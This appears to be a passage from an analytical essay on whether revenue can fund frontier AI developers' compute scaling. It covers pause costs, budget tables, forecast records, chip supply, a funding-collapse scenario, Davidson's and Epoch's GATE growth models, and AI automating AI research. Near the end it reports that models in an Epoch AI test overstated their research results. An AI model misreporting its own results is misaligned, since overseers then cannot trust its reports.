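Sharma suggests that boards ask how delaying a launch by 90 days would affect the company's cash, customers and computing bills. Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate. Its revenue grew by $5.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a delay stopped that growth for one quarter while existing customers stayed, the lost revenue would equal about 4% of the cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September. OpenAI's revenue grew by $3.3 billion in the same quarter. Losing that growth would have raised its adjusted loss for the quarter from $10.9 billion to $14.2 billion, and investors would have had to cover most of the difference.

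Pausing training costs a developer less at first than delaying a finished product, because the models already on sale keep bringing in revenue. OpenAI's revenue rose by almost half in the quarter that included its August pause and most of its September pause. Revenue from existing products therefore helps a developer afford a pause.

Investors' expectations make a pause more expensive. Prediction markets showed a 4% fall in Anthropic's valuation when its growth slowed. At its November valuation of $1.5 trillion, a similar fall would cost shareholders $60 billion, about eleven times the revenue lost in the 90-day example. Anthropic's managers can resist pressure from investors better than most. Delaware law requires the company to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose, and its founders control 50.1% of the ordinary shareholder vote, according to Anthropic's prospectus.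 But its employees also hold shares, and a lower share price makes later fundraising more expensive.

Anthropic owes $70.7 billion for compute in the year after September 2026, or nearly $18 billion a quarter, slightly more than its third-quarter revenue. Large sales helped it sign those contracts, but it needs larger sales to pay for them without drawing on its reserves. Those reserves can cover a short delay in sales growth, but a year without growth would be a serious problem.

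The open-weight lag also limits how long a leader can comfortably pause. At the frontier's usual rate, a two-week pause would mean losing about half a point of progress, which is small compared with an eight-point lead. If the closed developers all paused for four months and the open-weight developers kept their pace, customers could soon download models nearly as good as those the leaders were selling. The open-weight developers might slow down too, since they would have no new closed models to distil. But without an agreement that includes them, a long pause would cost the leaders much of the premium that pays for their research.

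## Models of what happens if revenue growth changes

Every dollar a developer spends on compute comes either from customers or from outside capital, so a simple budget shows how fast sales must grow for scaling to continue at its recent pace:

compute spending = *s* × revenue + outside capital.

Here *s* is the share of revenue left after salaries and other running costs. Outside capital includes money from earlier investors that the company still holds.

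### Can sales pay for four times as much compute?

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic brings in about $68 billion a year in revenue and spends about $40 billion on compute. Its compute spending has grown about fourfold a year. Another year at that pace would raise it to $160 billion, and revenue would have to grow 2.4 times to cover compute alone. If revenue only doubled, to $136 billion, it would fall $24 billion short of compute spending, not counting salaries.

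Staff and other running costs took about 27% of revenue in the third quarter, so *s* is about 0.73. If that share stays the same, the budget for $160 billion of compute looks like this:

| Revenue grows | Revenue ($ billion) | Left for compute ($ billion) | Outside capital needed ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 68 | 50 | 110 |
| 2 times | 136 | 99 | 61 |
| 2.4 times | 163 | 119 | 41 |
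| 3.2 times | 218 | 159 | 1 |
| 4 times | 272 | 199 | None, with 39 to spare |

To quadruple its compute spending without outside money, Anthropic needs its revenue to grow 3.2-fold in a year, or about 34% a quarter. Nolan reports growth of 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. Even the lower rate, sustained for a year, would multiply revenue by 4.6, so growth could slow a good deal more before it fell below the required 34%.

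Anthropic could cover a $61 billion gap for one year from the roughly $210 billion it has in reserve after its share offering. In the second year, compute spending would reach $640 billion, and a second doubling of revenue would leave only $199 billion to pay for it. After using up its remaining reserves, Anthropic would need about $290 billion of new money, more than it has raised in its history. Compute spending can outgrow revenue for long only if investors keep increasing their contributions.

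Anthropic doesn't have to quadruple its spending, however. Its signed contracts require $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026, which the $99 billion in the second row would cover. If revenue only doubled each year, scaling would therefore slow well before the company was in danger.

Computing capacity can also grow faster than spending. Epoch AI notes that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so four times the computing power should cost about 3.1 times as much. Revenue growth of 2.5 times would then be enough. But Epoch AI also reports that rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, which cancels a year of improvement.

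OpenAI starts from a weaker position, with about $40 billion of annualised revenue and $50 billion of planned compute spending for 2026. If it tripled that spending again, revenue would have to grow to 3.75 times its current level to cover compute alone.

The budget so far assumes that revenue and compute are independent, but more compute should lead to better models and more sales. Suppose revenue is proportional to compute spending raised to a power *e*. If *e* is 1, revenue can keep covering the same share of compute spending as both grow. If *e* is 0.5, quadrupling compute spending only doubles revenue, so outside capital has to cover a larger share of each round.

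Since 2023, Anthropic's revenue has grown about elevenfold a year and its compute spending fourfold, which corresponds to an *e* of about 1.7. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, *e* was only about 0.7. At that value, a fourfold rise in compute spending would bring 2.6 times the revenue, enough to cover compute but not salaries. Neither value of *e* measures cause and effect. Expensive short-term contracts distorted the third-quarter data, and research compute may take a year to produce anything customers can buy. But several more quarters with *e* below 1 would be an early sign that revenue can't sustain this growth in compute spending.

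### The record of revenue forecasts

The budget's results depend on a number that people have found hard to predict. The table compares several forecasts with what happened.

| Forecast | Predicted ($ billion) | Outcome ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's trend for OpenAI's run rate, August 2026 | 43 | Just over 40 |
| Epoch AI's trend for Anthropic's run rate, August 2026 | 43 | About 65 |
| OpenAI's budget for 2026 (2.2 times 2025) | 29 | 22 in nine months, probably 35–37 for the year |
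| Anthropic's projection for 2026 (at most 4 times 2025) | 18 | 33 in nine months |
| *AI 2027*, leading company's revenue in 2026 | 45 | 50 for Anthropic if the fourth quarter only equals the third |
| *Situational Awareness*, one company's run rate by mid-2026 | 100 | About 65 |

Epoch AI projected revenue by extending past growth of 3.4 times a year for OpenAI and 10 times a year for Anthropic. The projection worked well for OpenAI. Epoch AI had also found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed to 7 times a year since July 2025, and a statistical test moderately favoured a slowdown, but Anthropic's growth then sped up. This is a reason for caution about treating the slower third quarter of 2026 as the start of a lasting decline.

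*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own AI research. The forecasting company FutureSearch, which co-wrote parts of it, asked whether a real developer could earn enough to pay for such a project. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* describes a path from about $7 billion of annual revenue in early 2025 to roughly $100 billion by mid-2027. Agents would supply two-thirds of that total, with their revenue growing from $0.5 billion to $62.6 billion.

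To reach a revenue run rate of about $100 billion by June 2027, OpenAI would have to double its September 2026 rate of about $50 billion in nine months. That seems feasible, since its run rate tripled in the year to August. Anthropic would reach about $100 billion by the end of 2026 if it repeated its third-quarter growth in the fourth quarter.

FutureSearch seems to have been right about agents but less right about how customers would pay for them. It expected developers to charge a fraction of a worker's salary, and it rejected API sales as a major source of growth. But in the first half of 2026, about 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses that paid by usage, many of which ran coding agents.

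*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, forecast more revenue than any single company reached, though OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion by August. Most of the other forecasts were too low. Errors of 50% or more within a year are about as large as the difference between revenue doubling and tripling, so the budget is better for interpreting results as they arrive than for predicting them.

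Strong revenue doesn't confirm the rest of a forecast either. By early 2026, the *AI 2027* team judged that revenue was ahead of their scenario but that AI's contribution to AI research was growing somewhat more slowly than predicted.

### How long the leaders can outgrow the chip supply

Chip production can limit a developer's growth even when it has enough money. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. They can therefore increase their compute faster than the industry does for a while by taking over capacity that others would have used.

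Epoch AI's illustration starts from a 20% share. If the two companies quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, their share grows by a third each year:

share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*.

| Years | Share of world AI compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 5 | 84% |

The leaders' room to grow faster than total supply would run out sooner if Google, Meta and others expanded at the same pace. After that, the leaders could grow only about as fast as supply. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require capital spending on AI to more than double every year, even with better chips. It expects that spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, three doublings would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of today's world output.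 Epoch AI thinks growth like this is feasible only if AI starts to dramatically accelerate the whole economy.

If OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years, according to You and Bye. They call this extrapolation very naive, but use it to show that the companies' growth must either slow within that time or transform the economy.

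Progress can continue through a slowdown. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute has just tripled to 100 units, so that 67 of them are new. If spending then stays flat and each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year, the stock grows to 187 units after one year, 300 after two and 447 after three, ignoring chips that wear out. The annual growth factor falls from 3 to 1.9, 1.6 and then 1.5. Revenue would then matter mainly for how the slower-growing supply is split between the leading AI companies and everyone else.

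### If funding collapsed

Slower growth is a mild case. In a worse case, customers leave and investors stop funding the developer, which still owes money under its compute commitments.

Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and then an average of $117 billion a year through 2030. A rough test based on these payments assumes that staff and other costs stay at $18 billion a year and that no new outside money arrives.

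| | Revenue stays at $68 billion | Revenue halves to $34 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall in the year to September 2027 ($ billion) | 21 | 55 |
| Yearly shortfall after that ($ billion) | 67 | 101 |
| When reserves of $210 billion run out | Mid-2030 | Spring 2029 |

These dates would come later if Anthropic cancelled the contracts that still allow cancellation, and sooner if it used the extra capacity for which it hasn't agreed a fixed price. The dates suggest that a collapse in demand would take years to bankrupt the company. OpenAI is less able to withstand such a collapse, because it had an adjusted operating loss of nearly $11 billion in a single quarter even while its sales were rising fast.

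A developer that lost customers might at first have more compute for research, as in Amodei's example of weak sales. Scaling would slow later, when the company stopped signing contracts for new capacity. Someone who watched only the size of training runs might therefore notice the collapse in revenue a year or two late.

If a developer failed, its chips would still exist. Suppose a chip normally rents for $2 an hour and costs 50 cents an hour to power and maintain. If the original tenant is gone, the owner is better off renting the chip out for 60 cents an hour than switching it off. At that price, a laboratory that had lost 70% of its research budget could rent as much compute as before. Companies with profits from other businesses, such as Google and Meta, could expand cheaply.

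The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s ended in a similar way. Companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre for internet traffic that grew much more slowly than many of them had expected. Global Crossing and WorldCom both went bankrupt in 2002. Their lenders and shareholders lost a great deal, but new owners bought networks for a fraction of what they had cost, and the cheap capacity later helped online video and other services grow.

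AI chips would stay useful for less time than fibre, which lasts for decades and can carry more data when its owners replace the equipment at each end. If new chips keep giving 30% more computing power per dollar each year, those on sale in five years will offer 3.7 times as much per dollar as today's. The buildings and power connections would keep their value for longer than the chips. The two booms also differ in spare capacity, since much of the fibre was never in use, while AI companies were rationing their customers' usage in 2026.

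Stranded chips could also make later progress more abrupt by creating a compute overhang, which advocates of early release hope to avoid. The overhang would shrink as chips aged and owners scrapped them, so the risk of a sudden jump would be greatest in the first few years after the crash.

### Davidson's model of automation and investment

The budget takes revenue growth as given. Two larger models were built to explain growth in spending by linking it to what AI can do. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020.

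Davidson measures progress in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips count double. The simulation then repeats these steps:

1. The effective compute in the largest training run determines which tasks AI can perform.
2. AI takes over those tasks, which raises world output and speeds up research on chips and software.
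3. The richer economy spends more on compute, and each dollar buys more effective compute.
4. The next training run is larger, and AI can automate more tasks.

Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times the effective training compute of AI able to do 20% of them, though anything from 10 times to 100 million times seems plausible to him. A rough calculation that assumes no help from AI gives about eight years to close the gap. Adding more realistic bottlenecks raises this to 12 years, and including AI's contribution to research and output lowers it to five. Across 10,000 simulations with varied assumptions, the median was 2.9 years, and 80% of results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

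Higher spending accounts for much of the early speed, because developers can quickly devote a larger share of the world's chips to one training run. Once that share reaches its limit, worldwide spending on computation doubles about every three years in Davidson's model and contributes only about a quarter of the remaining growth. In the rough calculation, stopping that growth in spending would lengthen the passage from about eight years to ten. A real slump would cause a longer delay because it would also cut research on chips and software.

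In the model, spending grows faster after a "wake-up" point, which Davidson places where AI could automate 6% of tasks. He says the extra money could come from reinvested product revenue or from outside investors impressed by demonstrations, but he models neither in detail. A fall in sales therefore has no effect in the model unless the user lowers the growth of investment by hand.

Investors have since acted earlier than he assumed. By his figures, AI that could automate 6% of tasks would be worth about $3 trillion a year. In the summer of 2026, sales of generative AI were approaching $200 billion a year, while capital spending on AI was near $1 trillion. Sales probably understate what AI can do, but the early spending fits Christiano's expectation that hopes of future profit would fund much of the growth.

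Davidson also acknowledges that the simulation has no delay between developing and using AI, ignores shortages of training data, and assumes that more research always brings smooth improvement. After allowing for these weaknesses, he considered a transition of under a year somewhat more likely than the simulations suggest, because AI could improve in jumps, but otherwise expected the transition to take about 30% longer. Kannegieter, in a review that Davidson encouraged, gives five independent arguments for later dates.

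### GATE and its ideal investor

Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE, described in *GATE* (2025), is closer to standard economics. It calculates investment instead of assuming it. In the model, a single planner controls the world economy and decides each year how much to consume and how much to invest in chips, chip research, software research and ordinary capital. The planner aims to maximize the value people get from consumption over time.

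The planner's chips do two jobs. Some train larger models, which can automate more tasks, and the rest run "digital workers" that perform those tasks. Output rises, and the planner reinvests part of it. In simplified form, the stock of compute changes like this:

next year's compute = compute that still works + investment × computing power per dollar.

Better chips improve only what the planner buys next, while better software improves every chip already installed.

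GATE's planner invests heavily long before AI produces much. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the optimal investment for 2025 in the default simulation was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. The figure is so high because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so reaching full automation even slightly sooner can justify a huge cost.

With the default settings, world output grows by 23% in 2027. The hosts of the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* were astonished by this figure, and Potlogea and Ho also consider it extremely unlikely. They added two reasons for caution to the model: inventors capture only part of the benefit of research, and investors don't know how far automation can go. This lowered initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still many times the actual level. Potlogea and Ho see the gap as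 some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they allow that investors may have noticed a flaw in the model.

GATE can't show what would happen if revenue disappointed. It has no companies, prices or interest rates, so it doesn't model borrowing or repayment. It also rules out a lasting disappointment. The planner may fear that automation will stall at 30% of tasks, but every simulation assumes that full automation is possible, which real investors can't count on.

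Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the announcement accompanying the paper, recommends reading the results as general tendencies, not precise predictions. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model, thought the fixed relationship between human and AI labour was a more serious limitation. An AI that makes experienced workers more productive today might replace or supervise them later. He also suggested adding the forces that push real investment away from the planner's choice. For example, a company may overspend because it hopes to win most of a market and then charge high prices. Such a company would keep scaling through poor sales for longer than the planner would.

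Other critics think GATE is too cautious because it leaves out AI's effect on research in other fields and doesn't allow for AI improving its own software very quickly while the rest of the economy changes little. The second omission matters more for the link between money and progress, because a company whose AI could improve itself on existing chips would need less new revenue to keep advancing.

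### When AI does the research

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models judged who had led it, so 26% is probably an upper limit on the share Claude could have done alone.

Davidson's formulas give a rough estimate of how much that could speed up research. If AI automates a fraction *x* of research tasks, output rises by a factor of at least 1 / (1 − *x*), because people can concentrate on the rest. With unlimited AI labour, the maximum is 1 / (1 − *x*)³ under his best guess about bottlenecks. For *x* = 0.26, research would go 1.35 to 2.5 times as fast. The true gain is probably near the lower figure or below it, because AI that leads work under supervision has not fully automated it.

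Faster research could make up for slower revenue growth. In the earlier budget, Anthropic needed $160 billion to quadruple its compute spending, but doubled revenue left it with $99 billion. If AI helped researchers learn 1.6 times as much from each dollar of compute, they would achieve about as much with $99 billion as they otherwise would with $160 billion.

The best evidence for gains of that size comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), which tested how well models choose experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 planned experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments each time. To make the same progress, Opus 5.5 needed less than half the compute of the best of 24 human experts on each task. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

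Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also from October 2026, offers contrary evidence. It tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 only 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method, so their scores are weaker evidence of the ability to invent one.

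The two tests measure different skills. The first is choosing the next experiment well, which saves compute on a problem that someone has already defined. The second is inventing a new method, which can change how much compute the problem needs. On this evidence, AI can already help a developer do more research with the same budget, but it can't yet be relied on for the kind of discovery that would remove the need for a larger budget.

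In its amended prospectus, quoted by Rijo, Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". A prospectus has to warn of risks, so this is not a firm forecast, but Anthropic has little reason to alarm investors about something it considers remote.

Developers would still need money if AI became better at research, because AI researchers run on chips and need compute to test their ideas. Suppose Northfield, the imaginary developer from earlier, spends $8 billion on R&D compute and $2 billion on researchers. If AI did all the researchers' work at no extra cost, Northfield could move the $2 billion to compute, but that would buy only 25% more compute. It might then have far more good ideas than it could test, in which case an extra billion dollars of revenue would help its research more than before. If AI instead found ways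 to learn the same things from much smaller experiments, Northfield could keep improving its models through a year of flat sales.
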